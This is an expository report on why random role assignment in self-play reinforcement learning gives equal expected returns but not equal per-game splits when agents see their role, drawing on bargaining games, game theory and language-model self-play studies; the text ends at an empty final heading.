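# Why random role assignment in self-play fails to yield fairness when agents observe their role

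## Self-play, random roles and three meanings of fairness

Self-play trains an artificial agent at a game by having it play against current or past copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit it with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to supply examples of good play and the opponent improves as fast as the learner. OpenAI's agent for the team video game Dota 2 played 80 per cent of its training games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the older opponents kept the agent from forgetting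 how to play against a wide range of styles.

Many games give agents different positions, or *roles*, such as buyer and seller or first and second mover. A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. In modern systems a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's numbers, called its parameters. If the agent's observations include its role, the policy can act differently as buyer and as seller, which makes it a *role-conditioned policy*. The agent's *own return* counts only the agent's payoff, averaged over the games it plays.

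Developers now routinely train language models this way, with one model playing both roles and observing which role it has. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a single model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. They told the model in its prompt which player it was so that it could learn a distinct strategy for each position. In *EpiAgent* (2026), two agents that share one language model bargain with each other while each holds private information.

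### A pie of 10

The ultimatum game is the simplest setting for seeing how such a learner uses an advantage. Two players divide a pie of 10. The *proposer* makes one offer of a share to the *responder*, who can only accept or reject it. If the responder accepts, they divide the pie as proposed, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) treats the game as the standard model for studying fairness among learning agents.

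A simple policy for this game consists of two numbers, the offer *p* that the agent makes as proposer and the smallest offer *q* that it accepts as responder. The players reach a deal when *p* is at least *q*. If offers come in whole units, a responder who cares only about its own return accepts 1 because the alternative is nothing. A proposer who expects this offers 1 and keeps 9. An agent's *best response* is the behaviour that earns it the most given what the others do, and an *equilibrium* is a set of behaviours in which each is a best response to the rest. Offering 1 and accepting 1 is an equilibrium. Offering 5 to a responder who refuses anything less is also an equilibrium, but it depends on the responder being willing to reject an offer of 4 and get nothing. Since the proposer can secure the larger share when each side plays for itself, proposer is the *strong role* and responder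 is the *weak role*.

People play differently. In laboratory experiments, proposers typically offer around 40 per cent of the pie, and responders often reject offers below 30 per cent. Human behaviour is therefore not a reliable guide to how an agent will play if it learns only from its own return.

### Why a coin toss over roles looks fair

If a fair coin decides before every game which copy proposes, then over a long run of training the agent plays half its games in the strong role and half in the weak one, so it seems to have a reason to care about both. A habit of keeping 9 gains the agent as much when it proposes as it loses when it responds, so one might expect it to settle on a split near the middle.

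The hope that random roles will produce fairness goes back to the *veil of ignorance*, the idea that people choose fair rules when they do not know which position they will hold under them. The economist John Harsanyi asked what someone would choose for a society given "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual" (quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*). He concluded that they would favour the arrangement with the highest average welfare. The philosopher John Rawls built a theory of justice on a similar device, but his conclusion included a guaranteed minimum for everybody. His account of what goes wrong without the veil applies directly to the proposer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that people who know they are powerful can use their "threat advantage" to extract favourable terms from those who are not. Binmore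 (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, describes the position behind the veil as a lottery over roles, in which trampling on whoever comes last is less appealing because you may come last yourself.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) imagine a designer who must program self-driving taxis before knowing where each will start or what type it will be. If every taxi is equally likely to end up in any situation, the game of choosing plans in advance is symmetric, even if the town is not. They credit the idea to Rawls and Harsanyi, and they expect such symmetry to be common where AI systems run the same code or the same learned parameters. Two features of their work limit how much it can reassure us about fairness. First, all the players in their games receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict over how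 to divide it. Second, the taxis share a strategy that prescribes different acts in different situations, so they need not behave alike. Two players can likewise share the plan "keep 9 when proposing, take 1 when responding".

Timing also matters. Binmore describes two foragers, Adam and Eve, who search for food separately and agree beforehand how to share on days when only one of them finds any. Their uncertainty is real, like that of an agent awaiting the coin toss, whereas Rawls's parties have to pretend not to know who they are. But the foragers make their agreement while they are still uncertain, and something must then make the lucky one keep it. Binmore's answer is that they will need each other again. An agent in ordinary self-play makes no such agreement and acts only after it learns its role.

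### Three things fairness can mean

Part of the appeal of random roles comes from running together several properties that all go by the name of fairness.

The first meaning is *equal expected returns*, where each copy has the same expected return before roles are assigned. The second is an *equal split*, where both roles get the same share within a single game. The third is *role-independent behaviour*, where the agent acts the same way whichever role it has. This needs some interpretation in the ultimatum game, because responders make no offers. A natural reading is that the share the agent offers as proposer, *p*, equals the smallest share it accepts as responder, *q*.

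A few policies, each playing against its own copy, are enough to pull these properties apart.

| Offer *p* | Smallest offer accepted *q* | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Average per copy | Equal split? | Same standard in both roles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 | no | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | no | no |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes | no |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | yes | yes |

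Consistency and equal division do not imply each other. The policy in the top row is consistent, since it offers 1 and would accept 1, but it leaves the weak role with a tenth of the pie. The policy that offers 5 but would accept 1 applies a double standard, yet it splits every pie equally.

The column of averages is constant because, with a fair coin, a copy expects to collect ½(10 − *p*) + ½*p* = 5 for any accepted offer *p*. Random assignment therefore equalizes expected returns without any learning or any change in how the agent treats the other side. Both copies get nothing when an offer is rejected, so if the responder accepts a fraction *a* of offers, the average is 5*a*. The average therefore shows only how often the players reach a deal, not how they split the 10.

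This result depends on the players being identical copies. Suppose a hard bargainer, who offers 1 and refuses anything below 5, meets a soft one, who offers 5 and accepts anything from 1 upwards. The hard bargainer gets 9 as proposer and 5 as responder, an average of 7, while the soft one averages 3. The coin is still fair and both players have the same opportunities, but the hard bargainer uses them at the other's expense. In self-play against current copies, neither player is softer than the other, so even this inequality disappears from the averages.

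### How an average hides a lopsided split

This arithmetic matters when people interpret results in a training log. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over groceries, with the same model as buyer and seller. Each side has a walk-away price, and payoffs are scaled so that the surplus, the gap between the two prices, equals 1. Averaged over both roles and 320 negotiations per model, all five off-the-shelf models scored about 0.5, which the paper calls the fair-split point under self-play.

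The label is easy to misread, because these models nearly always reached a deal, and that alone puts the average share over the two roles near 0.5. When the seller knew both walk-away prices and the buyer knew only its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 0.701 of the surplus as buyer and 0.287 as seller. With the information reversed, it took 0.318 as buyer and 0.682 as seller. (In both cases the uninformed side took more, contrary to what bargaining theory predicts.) Each pair of shares adds up to the fraction of negotiations that ended in a deal, 0.988 and 1.00, so the average over the two roles must equal half the deal rate.

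The split has to be measured game by game as well as by role. Over all four of the study's information conditions, the same model averaged about 0.52 as buyer and 0.48 as seller, because large advantages for the buyer in some games cancelled large advantages for the seller in others.

The researchers had not trained those models to bargain. Miceli-Barone and his co-authors also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, through the kind of self-play described above. One small set of added parameters served both roles. The learner was assigned a role uniformly at random and rewarded with its own share of the surplus. It learned a role-conditioned policy. Against an untrained opponent, it pushed the price down as buyer and up as seller, with a larger effect as seller. When both sides used the policy, prices moved in the seller's favour in three of the four information conditions and hardly moved in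 the fourth, where only the seller knew both prices.

In one of the affected conditions, the buyer knew both prices and the seller knew only its own. Training with one of the two learning algorithms raised the seller's payoff by about 0.15 and cut the buyer's by about 0.22, counting failed negotiations as zero. A log of average returns over both roles would have shown only a drop from 0.45 to roughly 0.415, which looks like a slight loss of efficiency, although the difference between the seller's and buyer's payoffs had shifted by 0.37 of the surplus. This example is enough to show that the average can hide a shift between roles, though it covers only one base model in one bargaining game. Unlike the rules of the ultimatum game, this game's rules do not give either side an obvious advantage.

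Some training methods also remove the difference between roles from the learning signal. SPIRAL keeps a running average of the payoff for each role in each game and scores the model by the difference between its payoff and that average. In the ultimatum game, if proposers usually collect 9 and responders 1, a proposer who gets 9 and a responder who gets 1 both score zero. Subtracting the average reduces noise, since one role may be better than the other, and it does not cause the unequal split. But the resulting learning signal includes no penalty for the inequality. Three of the four self-play methods that *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) uses as comparisons treat the roles separately in a similar way, and one of that paper's own test games is bargaining over a fixed fund.

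### The argument to be tested

Equal expected returns are a reasonable kind of fairness when two people want something indivisible and toss a coin for it. A pie can be divided, however, and a lottery over who takes nine-tenths of it is a poor substitute for an even split. Random role assignment also tends to stop when training does. A company that deploys a trained agent as its seller does not swap roles with its customers, so they face the policy's behavior as a seller but never receive the seller's returns that were included in the average. From here on, this report therefore uses "fairness" to mean an equal split within each game and refers to the other two meanings by their own names.

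The argument against random roles is that an agent that observes its role and maximises its own return learns whatever earns most in each role separately. Drawing the roles at random changes how often it practises each one, but gives it no reason to leave more for the other side in either role. On this argument, only three things can bring about fairness: *role-blindness*, where the agent must act without observing its role; *parameter sharing*, where one set of learned numbers controls both roles; or *ex ante commitment*, where the agent fixes its policy before the roles are known.

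## Why the average over random roles splits into one best response per role

The argument that random roles give an agent no reason to share rests on a short piece of algebra. Write a role-conditioned policy for the ultimatum game as a pair (π_P, π_R), where π_P is what the agent does as proposer and π_R is what it does as responder. The opponent has a policy of the same kind, (σ_P, σ_R). Let U_P(*a*, *b*) stand for the proposer's payoff when the proposer plays *a* and the responder plays *b*, and U_R(*a*, *b*) for the responder's payoff in the same game. If a fair coin decides the roles, the agent's own return is

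J = ½ U_P(π_P, σ_R) + ½ U_R(σ_P, π_R)

The agent's behaviour as proposer affects only the first term, and its behaviour as responder only the second. If some other offer would earn more against σ_R, the agent could raise J by switching to that offer and responding as before, because the first term would rise and the second would not change. The same argument applies to its responses, so a policy that maximises J is a best response in each role. Conversely, a policy that is a best response in each role maximises both terms and therefore J.

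What the agent collects as responder depends on σ_P, the opponent's offer, which the agent does not choose. A habit of keeping 9 therefore helps the agent as proposer without hurting it as responder, whereas the case for random roles relied on these two effects cancelling out. If the agent becomes more generous as proposer, the first term falls and the second does not change.

### What the odds of each role change

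None of this depends on the coin being fair. If the agent proposes with probability λ, its return is λU_P(π_P, σ_R) + (1 − λ)U_R(σ_P, π_R). Multiplying a payoff by a positive number does not change which behaviour makes it largest, so an agent that proposes in 99 games out of 100 has the same best policy as one that proposes in 1 out of 100. The exceptions are λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the agent never plays one of the roles, so its policy for that role can be anything without affecting its return.

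The odds do affect how fast each half improves. Many self-play learners take small steps in the direction that raises the return, and the size of the step in each half is proportional to how often that role comes up. With λ = 0.01, the proposing half improves roughly a fiftieth as fast as it would with a fair coin.

Berger (1998), in *Best Response Adaptation for Role Games*, studied a large population whose members occasionally switch roles and occasionally revise their behaviour to a best response. He showed that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, with a unique equilibrium, the population ends up in the same state regardless of how often members switch roles or revise and how many are in each role. The theorem does not cover the ultimatum game, because a rejection destroys the whole pie and the game has many equilibria. The relative speed of the two halves can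 then influence which equilibrium the agents reach, although it does not change the best response to any given opponent.

### From an even split to 9 to 1

Suppose a population of identical agents offers 5 and accepts any offer of at least 1. They split every pie equally and average 5. A learner trained against them already gets 5 as responder and can do no better in that role. As proposer, it gains one unit for each unit it cuts from its offer, down to an offer of 1. Because it proposes half the time, each unit cut raises its average by half a unit. Self-play then replaces the opponents with copies of the improved learner.

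| Stage | Learner offers | Opponent offers | Learner gets as proposer | Learner gets as responder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The learner cuts its offer | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Copies of the learner replace the opponents | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 |

Once every agent has made the same change, the gain disappears and the average returns to 5, but the split does not return to where it was. Against copies that offer 1, a learner that went back to offering 5 would average 3, and one that refused offers of 1 would average 4.5. The learner can't improve in either role, so training stays at 9 to 1.

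This path assumes that the learner kept its old threshold of 1, although a threshold of 5 earns just as much while everybody offers 5. If the copies had drifted to a threshold of 5 before their offers fell to 1, they would have stopped reaching deals. The learner would then have had reason to raise its offers and lower its threshold. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) describes such races between offers and thresholds in a computer model of the ultimatum game, and reports that the outcome can be sensitive to the model's parameters. A learner that proposes more often than it responds would presumably adjust its offers faster, which would favour the responder. Uneven role odds might therefore soften the split, but the agent would still not be weighing one role against the other.

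### Role games

Game theorists have long used the construction behind this result. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, describe it as role-based symmetrization. Chance gives each player one of two roles with probability ½, the players play the original game in those roles, and a strategy specifies what to do in both. They compare it to chess, where a good player must know how to play both White and Black. The enlarged game is *symmetric*, meaning the players are interchangeable. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) notes that earlier work has connected fairness with the premise that any participant might get any position. That premise makes the participants interchangeable without making the positions any more equal.

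The split also occurs without chance. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, describe a symmetrization due to John von Neumann in which two players play a zero-sum game twice, once in each position, and add up their payoffs. A plan that fixes one action for each position is an equilibrium strategy of this double game exactly when each action is a best response to the other in the original game. The split therefore comes from adding up payoffs from different games, and a coin toss is one way to do that.

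In *On Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson (1963) went beyond zero-sum games and showed that every two-person game has two equivalent symmetric games, whose symmetric equilibria yield equilibria of the original. In the construction that now carries their initials, as *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games* (Bilò and Mavronicolas, 2019) describes it, players choose their roles rather than having them assigned at random. Each player picks a side of the game and a strategy for that side, and both get nothing if they pick the same side. Even so, Bilò and Mavronicolas proved that when every payoff is 0 or 1, and under a mild extra condition, every equilibrium of the symmetric game is a mixture built from equilibria of the original.

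The *role game* in Berger (2002), *A general model of best response adaptation*, is the version closest to self-play. One of his examples is traffic, where the same people are sometimes drivers and sometimes pedestrians and behave differently in each role. A strategy is a pair of actions, one for each role, so ten possible offers and ten possible thresholds make 100 strategies. The payoff is the average over the two roles, as in the formula for J. Berger proves that a strategy is a best response in the role game exactly when its two parts are best responses in the underlying game, and that the same holds for equilibria. So drawing roles at random doesn't add a fair equilibrium to a game or remove an unfair one.

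His result also covers policies that randomise. An agent might flip a private coin before each game and be tough in both roles on heads and soft in both on tails. It would earn exactly as much as an agent that randomised separately in each role with the same frequencies, because an agent plays only one role in each game.

### Which policies survive small changes

Biologists reached a stronger version of the result by asking which behaviours can persist in a population. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everybody uses it, no rare alternative can spread. The alternative must either earn less against the established strategy or, if it earns the same, do worse against copies of itself than the established strategy does against those copies. In *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (a 1978 working paper, published in a journal in 1980),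 the economist Reinhard Selten studied strategies that depend on an animal's role, such as owner or intruder. He proved that such a strategy is evolutionarily stable only if it is a *strict* equilibrium, one in which any change of behaviour in either role makes the player worse off.

Geritz (2011) gives a short proof in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. Suppose some other way of responding earns just as much against the established proposers, and consider a mutant that responds this way but proposes like everybody else. Against the established strategy, the mutant earns the same as everybody else. When it meets another mutant, its opponent also proposes in the established way, so the new responses again earn what the old ones would have. The mutant never does worse, so the established strategy fails the test.

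The theorem rules out the even split in the ultimatum game. If everybody offers 5 and refuses less, a mutant that would accept 4 earns just as much, because nobody offers 4. The same is true of every equilibrium in which the offer is above the minimum. If the minimum offer is 1, the only strict equilibrium is the policy that offers 1 and accepts 1, because a lower offer is impossible and a higher offer or a refusal earns less. *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extends the result to sets of equilibria, but the even split still fails. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the payoff, and it leads from the policy that offers 5 and refuses less to the policy that offers 5 and accepts 1, which is not an equilibrium.

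Roles can produce unequal outcomes even when neither role gives an advantage. In Geritz's example, two animals contest a territory worth R. Each can fight for it (Hawk) or only display (Dove), and an injured animal loses more than R. Fighting as owner and backing down as intruder is evolutionarily stable, and so is the reverse. In both cases one animal gets the whole territory and the other gets nothing, although animals that are owner and intruder equally often have the same expected return. The two animals need not differ in strength, as long as both can tell which one is the owner.

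Redrawing the roles may even help sustain such a convention. The biologist Alan Grafen argues that animals will not follow a convention that always makes them lose if winning contests matters a great deal for their reproduction. An animal whose role changes from contest to contest does not always lose, so it lacks this reason to break the convention.

### Planning before and after the coin toss

Harsanyi proved a general form of the separation for games in which chance gives each player a *type*, a piece of private information such as the player's costs. A role works like a type that both sides can see. *Bayesian open games* (2019) defines a player's ex ante utility, the utility before anybody knows any types, as a weighted sum of the utilities the player would expect as each type. J is such a sum, with the two roles as the types.

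Harsanyi (1967) states in *Games with Incomplete Information* that a player who maximises this overall expectation also maximises the expectation for each type, except possibly for types that occur with probability zero. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* adds that each equilibrium found by planning in advance corresponds to one found type by type, and vice versa.

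Harsanyi also describes a model, suggested to him by Selten, in which a separate player stands for each type and a lottery decides which of them takes part. In self-play, this would replace the one agent with two players, a permanent proposer and a permanent responder, who would each sit out half the games and earn nothing in those games. Sitting out halves the proposer's average earnings from every possible offer, so the same offer remains best and the lottery gives the proposer no reason to be more generous.

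This equivalence is a problem for one of the three proposed remedies, committing to a policy before the roles are known. An agent that plans alone and takes its opponent's plan as given chooses the same policy before the coin toss as after it. Early commitment therefore helps only if it changes something else, such as what the agent can assume about its opponent's plan. Harsanyi himself warned against relying uncritically on the table of advance plans and their average payoffs. In the sequel, he argues that the table is often a highly unsatisfactory picture of the situation, and he gives the example of a cooperative game, in which players can make binding agreements.

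### When the best response is fair

The separation means that each half of the policy will be a best response, but a best response need not be selfish in its effects. If responders refuse anything below 5, the selfish choice is to offer 5, and responders lose nothing by keeping that threshold as long as nobody offers less. Gale and colleagues point out that every possible offer, paired with an equal threshold, is an equilibrium of the ultimatum game. The lowest offer stands out only because it is the one *subgame-perfect* equilibrium, meaning that each player would still be choosing a best response in situations that never come up. So whether self-play ends in an even split depends on whether anything keeps responders willing to refuse low offers.

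In ordinary self-play, learning agents explore, so they sometimes try actions other than the one they currently prefer. Suppose that every copy normally offers 5 and refuses anything lower, but that 2 per cent of offers come out as 1. A responder that would accept 1 earns 0.02 more per game in that role than one that refuses. The difference is tiny, but it always favours accepting, because refusing money in a one-off game never raises the responder's return. If low offers never occurred, the agent would get no feedback on how it would answer them, and its threshold could drift without affecting its return.

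Meanwhile, the proposer's incentives change. If responders accept an offer of 1 with probability *a*, making that offer earns 9*a* on average, compared with a certain 5 from offering half. Once *a* passes 5/9, about 56 per cent, the low offer earns more. Proposers then switch to it, and a responder who refuses low offers loses an average of 1 per game instead of 0.02. The even split can therefore look stable for a long time while the threat of refusal weakens, and then collapse quickly.

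Gale and colleagues analyse the same process in a game with only two offers. The proposer can offer half of a pie of 4, which the responder always accepts, or offer 1 and keep 3 if the responder agrees. Offering half earns the proposer more on average as long as fewer than two-thirds of responders would accept 1. In their model, strategies spread according to how much they earn, and occasional errors keep every strategy in play. When proposers make errors, they undermine the even split by producing low offers, since responders who refuse these earn less than those who accept. Errors by responders help to preserve the even split, because random answers move the share who refuse towards a half.

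The outcome depends on the ratio of error size to learning speed. The even split can survive only if this ratio is more than about 5.8 times as high for responders as for proposers. Otherwise, the population ends up with low offers that everybody accepts. With offers of 5 and 1 from a pie of 10, the same equations give a higher threshold of about 18, because the low offer is more tempting.

Their simulations of a fuller game, with a pie of 40 and 40 possible offers, gave the responder a larger share, but still far less than half. When the simulations started from an equal mix of all strategies and responders were at least ten times as error-prone as proposers, the usual offer settled at 9, or 22.5 per cent of the pie. With equal error rates it settled at 7, and when proposers were a hundred times more error-prone than responders, it fell to 1. Making an even split by far the most common error,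 with a probability of up to 0.95, had almost no effect. Responders who rejected anything below 20 earned too little, because very few proposers offered that much, and learning eliminated their strategy.

Gale and colleagues argue that responders probably do make more errors, since people pay less attention when less is at stake, and a responder facing low offers has little to lose. This is a plausible explanation of why people in laboratories do not play the subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is what they set out to explain. But their results require learners who react only weakly to small differences in payoff, and they exclude learners who switch completely to the better action however small the difference. The better a self-play learner is at finding a best response, the less it can rely on this kind of protection.

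### What the derivation assumes

The derivation uses five assumptions, and dropping any one of them changes a different step.

- The agent observes its role. If it could not, the same behaviour would have to serve in both terms of J, and the agent could no longer improve one while leaving the other alone.
- The two halves of the policy can vary independently. This is true of a policy that consists of two separate numbers, but only approximately true of a neural network. When one language model plays both sides, as in *Breaking the Impasse*, an update from a game it played as one side also alters the parameters it uses on the other. Lees (2026), in *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, trained a game-playing program on a board game in which 16 attackers face 8 defenders and a king. He gave the network separate outputs for the two sides, and training still suffered from what he calls catastrophic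 forgetting between roles. Karen Page and Martin Nowak removed the independence on purpose, in simulations with players who offer what they would themselves accept.
- The opponent stays fixed while the agent works out its best response. If every change in the agent's policy changed the opponent's policy in the same way, each half would appear in both terms. In the ultimatum game the effects of a lower offer would then cancel, provided the responder still accepted, and the agent would be indifferent between an even split and 9 to 1.
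- The players meet once. A responder who refuses an offer of 1 loses 1 and cannot get a better offer next time, whereas in repeated play a refusal can pay for itself.
- The return counts only the agent's own payoff. The separation itself does not need this assumption. If the agent also valued what the other side received, J would still split into one term for each role, but the best offer in the proposer's term could be a generous one.

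## Hiding the role from the agent

A role-blind policy has a single behaviour π for both positions, so the agent's return becomes

J = ½ U₁(π, σ) + ½ U₂(σ, π)

Here U₁ and U₂ are the payoffs of the two roles, and σ is the opponent's behaviour. The agent can't follow a rule such as "the first role gets more", since it doesn't know who has the first role.

The ultimatum game is poorly suited to studying this because proposers and responders make different kinds of decisions. The *demand game*, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, gives both players the same choice. Each demands a share of a pie of 10 without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, each gets a *fallback* payment, which is 0 in the simplest version. Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues allow only demands of 4, 5 and 6 in *Fairness and Signaling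 in Bargaining Games*.

| Own demand | Opponent demands 4 | Opponent demands 5 | Opponent demands 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a coin toss labels one copy blue and the other red before each game, and both can see the labels. The labels don't affect the payoffs, but they allow three equilibria in which each player makes a definite demand: 6 for blue and 4 for red, 5 for each, or 4 for blue and 6 for red. In all three, the demands add up to the whole pie, so a player who asks for more loses the deal and one who asks for less gets less. A role-conditioned policy can follow any of these conventions, and all of them average 5 per copy.

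Without labels, the agents cannot carry out either of the two unequal conventions. If the policy demands 6, both copies demand 6 and get nothing. If it demands 4, they leave 2 unclaimed, and either would do better by demanding 6. The only demand that is a best response to itself is 5.

A role-blind policy can still randomise, however. A demand of 4 always pays 4. If the opponent demands 4 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3, a demand of 6 also pays 4 on average, and a demand of 5 pays only 3⅓. The mixture is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays each copy no more than the disadvantaged label gets under the 6-to-4 convention. In four games out of nine, both copies demand 4 and waste part of the pie, and in one out of nine both demand 6 and get nothing. In the other four, one copy gets 6 and the other gets 4. So role-blindness does not guarantee an equal split within each game,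 although here it does prevent either label from doing better on average. (Another equilibrium mixes all three demands, but it is unstable: if demands of 5 become slightly more common, 5 becomes the best demand.)

Learning populations usually end up at the equal split rather than the wasteful mixture. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains that the equal split is the only state of an unlabelled population in which any two members who meet divide the whole pie. This raises average payoffs, which tends to draw learners towards that state.

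### Labels with no meaning

*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) presents a computer model that is the classic demonstration of what labels can do. Randomly paired agents play the demand game. Each demands 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and assumes that the next one will choose from the same distribution. It usually makes the demand with the largest expected share, but with a small probability it picks a demand at random.

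They first ran the model without labels. In one run with 100 agents, a memory of 10 opponents and a 20 per cent chance of a random choice, nearly all the agents had learned after 80 periods to expect opponents to demand half the pie. From a different starting point, the population fell into what they call a fractious state, in which agents demand either 70 or 30 and often fail to match. Agents received only about a quarter of the pie on average, and the state lasted more than a billion periods. An agent that has never met a demand for half has no reason to try one, because demanding half earns less than demanding 70 when opponents demand either 30 or 70. But the fractious state did not produce separate classes, since the same agents sometimes demanded 70 and sometimes 30.

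Axtell and his co-authors then gave half of the agents a dark tag and the other half a light one. The tags had no effect on payoffs, memory or ability, but agents kept separate records of dark and light opponents and replied to each group according to its record. With 100 agents and a memory of 20 opponents, one run reached equal sharing both within and between the groups after 150 periods. In another, after 225 periods, each group shared equally among its own members, but dark agents demanded 70 from light agents, who demanded 30. In a third run, dark agents again took 70 from light agents, who were also in a fractious state among themselves.

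Both groups in these runs were making their best response to what they expected. Light agents expected dark agents to demand 70, so they asked for 30, which confirmed what the dark agents expected. Axtell and colleagues show mathematically that equal sharing is favoured in the very long run if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length, and random choices are rare. But they could not measure how long the unequal conventions last, because agents so rarely escaped them, even in populations of 20. The paper illustrates its outcomes with single runs and does not report how often each occurs, though O'Connor writes that two groups in this model most often reach the fair convention.

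Agents in the model keep their tags for life, whereas self-play redraws the roles before every game. Redrawing the tags would even out what agents get on average. But by Berger's theorem on role games, it would not change the equilibria, so each light copy would still get 30 in its game.

How easily such a convention starts depends on how the agents learn. In *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity*, Weisbuch (2018) studies a version in which agents keep a running score of what each demand has earned them and favour the demands with higher scores. This resembles reinforcement learning more than counting opponents' demands does. When any agent could meet any other, discrimination by tag appeared only if the agents' initial preferences already leaned that way. Weisbuch therefore describes the result as the persistence of discrimination rather than the emergence of classes.

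A small statistical difference between groups can lead agents to start treating them differently. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to gather wood or stone and sell it to another network, which had to guess which resource each seller was offering. The buyer saw only an identity code for each seller. When the codes were unrelated to skill, the buyer learned to recognise individuals, and its guesses matched their skills 95 per cent of the time. When similar codes usually meant similar skills, sellers with the less common skill increasingly gathered and sold the resource they were bad at, because the buyer expected it from them. The experiment did not involve dividing a pie, but it shows that networks trained on their own rewards can also learn to follow a label that leaves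 some of them worse off.

### What an unequal convention needs

O’Connor lists three preconditions for inequity to emerge in models of this kind:

1. Individuals recognise social categories.
2. They condition their behaviour on those categories.
3. They learn to take actions that benefit themselves.

Ordinary self-play with visible roles meets all three conditions by design. Hiding the role removes the first, and the second cannot hold without it.

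These conditions make inequity possible but not certain, as the fair runs with tags show. Inequity can also arise without labels. Weisbuch placed agents on a grid where each played only with its four nearest neighbours. Without any tags, parts of the grid settled into a chessboard pattern, with agents who demanded 70 surrounded by agents who demanded 30. An agent's position had the same effect as a label, because each agent met the same neighbours repeatedly and learned its own habits. A single role-blind policy that controlled every agent could produce such a stable pattern only if it could observe each agent's position or remember earlier games.

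### Labels that agents can copy or misread

Popa-Wyatt and colleagues studied unreliable labels, a less extreme case than hiding a role completely. They simulated 50 blue and 50 red agents who played the demand game with demands of 4, 5 and 6. Each agent had one demand for opponents who showed tag A and one for opponents who showed tag B. In every round, each agent played against all the others. The simulation then paired agents of the same colour, and the less successful agent in each pair copied the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap between their payoffs.

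The simulations also gave blue agents a better fallback. Suppose a failed deal pays 3 to blue and 0 to red, and that each faces opponents who make the three demands equally often. Blue then earns an average of 4 by demanding 6, the same as from the safe demand of 4, and 4⅓ by demanding 5. Red earns only 2 by demanding 6 and 3⅓ by demanding 5, so the safe demand is best for red. Red agents therefore tend to learn to demand 4, and blue's best response is to demand 6. An equal split is still an equilibrium, but a learning population is less likely to reach it. The higher the blue fallback, the more often the simulations ended with blue agents getting 6.

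In one set of simulations, the tags started out matching the groups, but each agent had a 2 per cent chance per round of copying the tag of a randomly chosen agent from either group. Fair outcomes were much more common than with fixed tags, especially when the blue agents had a better fallback. If red agents were heading for a convention that gave them 4, they could escape it by adopting the blue tag. Fairness remained likely when only red agents could copy tags, but when only blue agents could, the outcome tended to favour blue because blue agents learned to keep a tag that set them apart.

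In another set of runs, agents could not choose their tags, but each showed the other group's tag with a fixed probability. The fallbacks were 3 for blue and 0 for red throughout. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended in an equal split between the groups and the percentage that ended with blue agents demanding 6 and red agents 4.

| Chance of showing the other group's tag | Only reds unreliable: equal split | Only reds unreliable: blue gets 6 | Only blues unreliable: equal split | Only blues unreliable: blue gets 6 |
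|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 | 72 | 26 | 72 |
| 25% | 43 | 56 | 88 | 10 |
| 50% | 52 | 46 | 92 | 3 |
| 75% | 83 | 6 | 96 | 0 |
| 100% | 95 | 0 | 93 | 0 |

If blue agents show the wrong tag a quarter of the time, the convention that favours them nearly disappears, but if red agents show the wrong tag equally often, that convention still emerges in more than half of the runs.

Blue agents lose more when a blue agent is misread than when a red agent is. Suppose both groups share equally among themselves, but blue agents demand 6 from anyone with a red tag. If a blue agent accidentally shows a red tag and meets a red agent, it demands 6, while the red agent takes it for one of its own and demands 5, so the deal fails. If a red agent accidentally shows a blue tag and meets a blue agent, the blue agent demands 5 and the red agent demands 4. Both get what they asked for, and the blue agent receives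 only one unit less than it would have if the tag had been correct.

The results suggest that hiding a role imperfectly might be enough to prevent an unequal convention, provided that the signs of the strong role are unreliable. But the simulated agents learned by imitation in a game where the worst convention is 6 to 4. A reinforcement learner that can gain much more by identifying its role has a much stronger incentive to detect faint clues.

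### How a hidden role gets out

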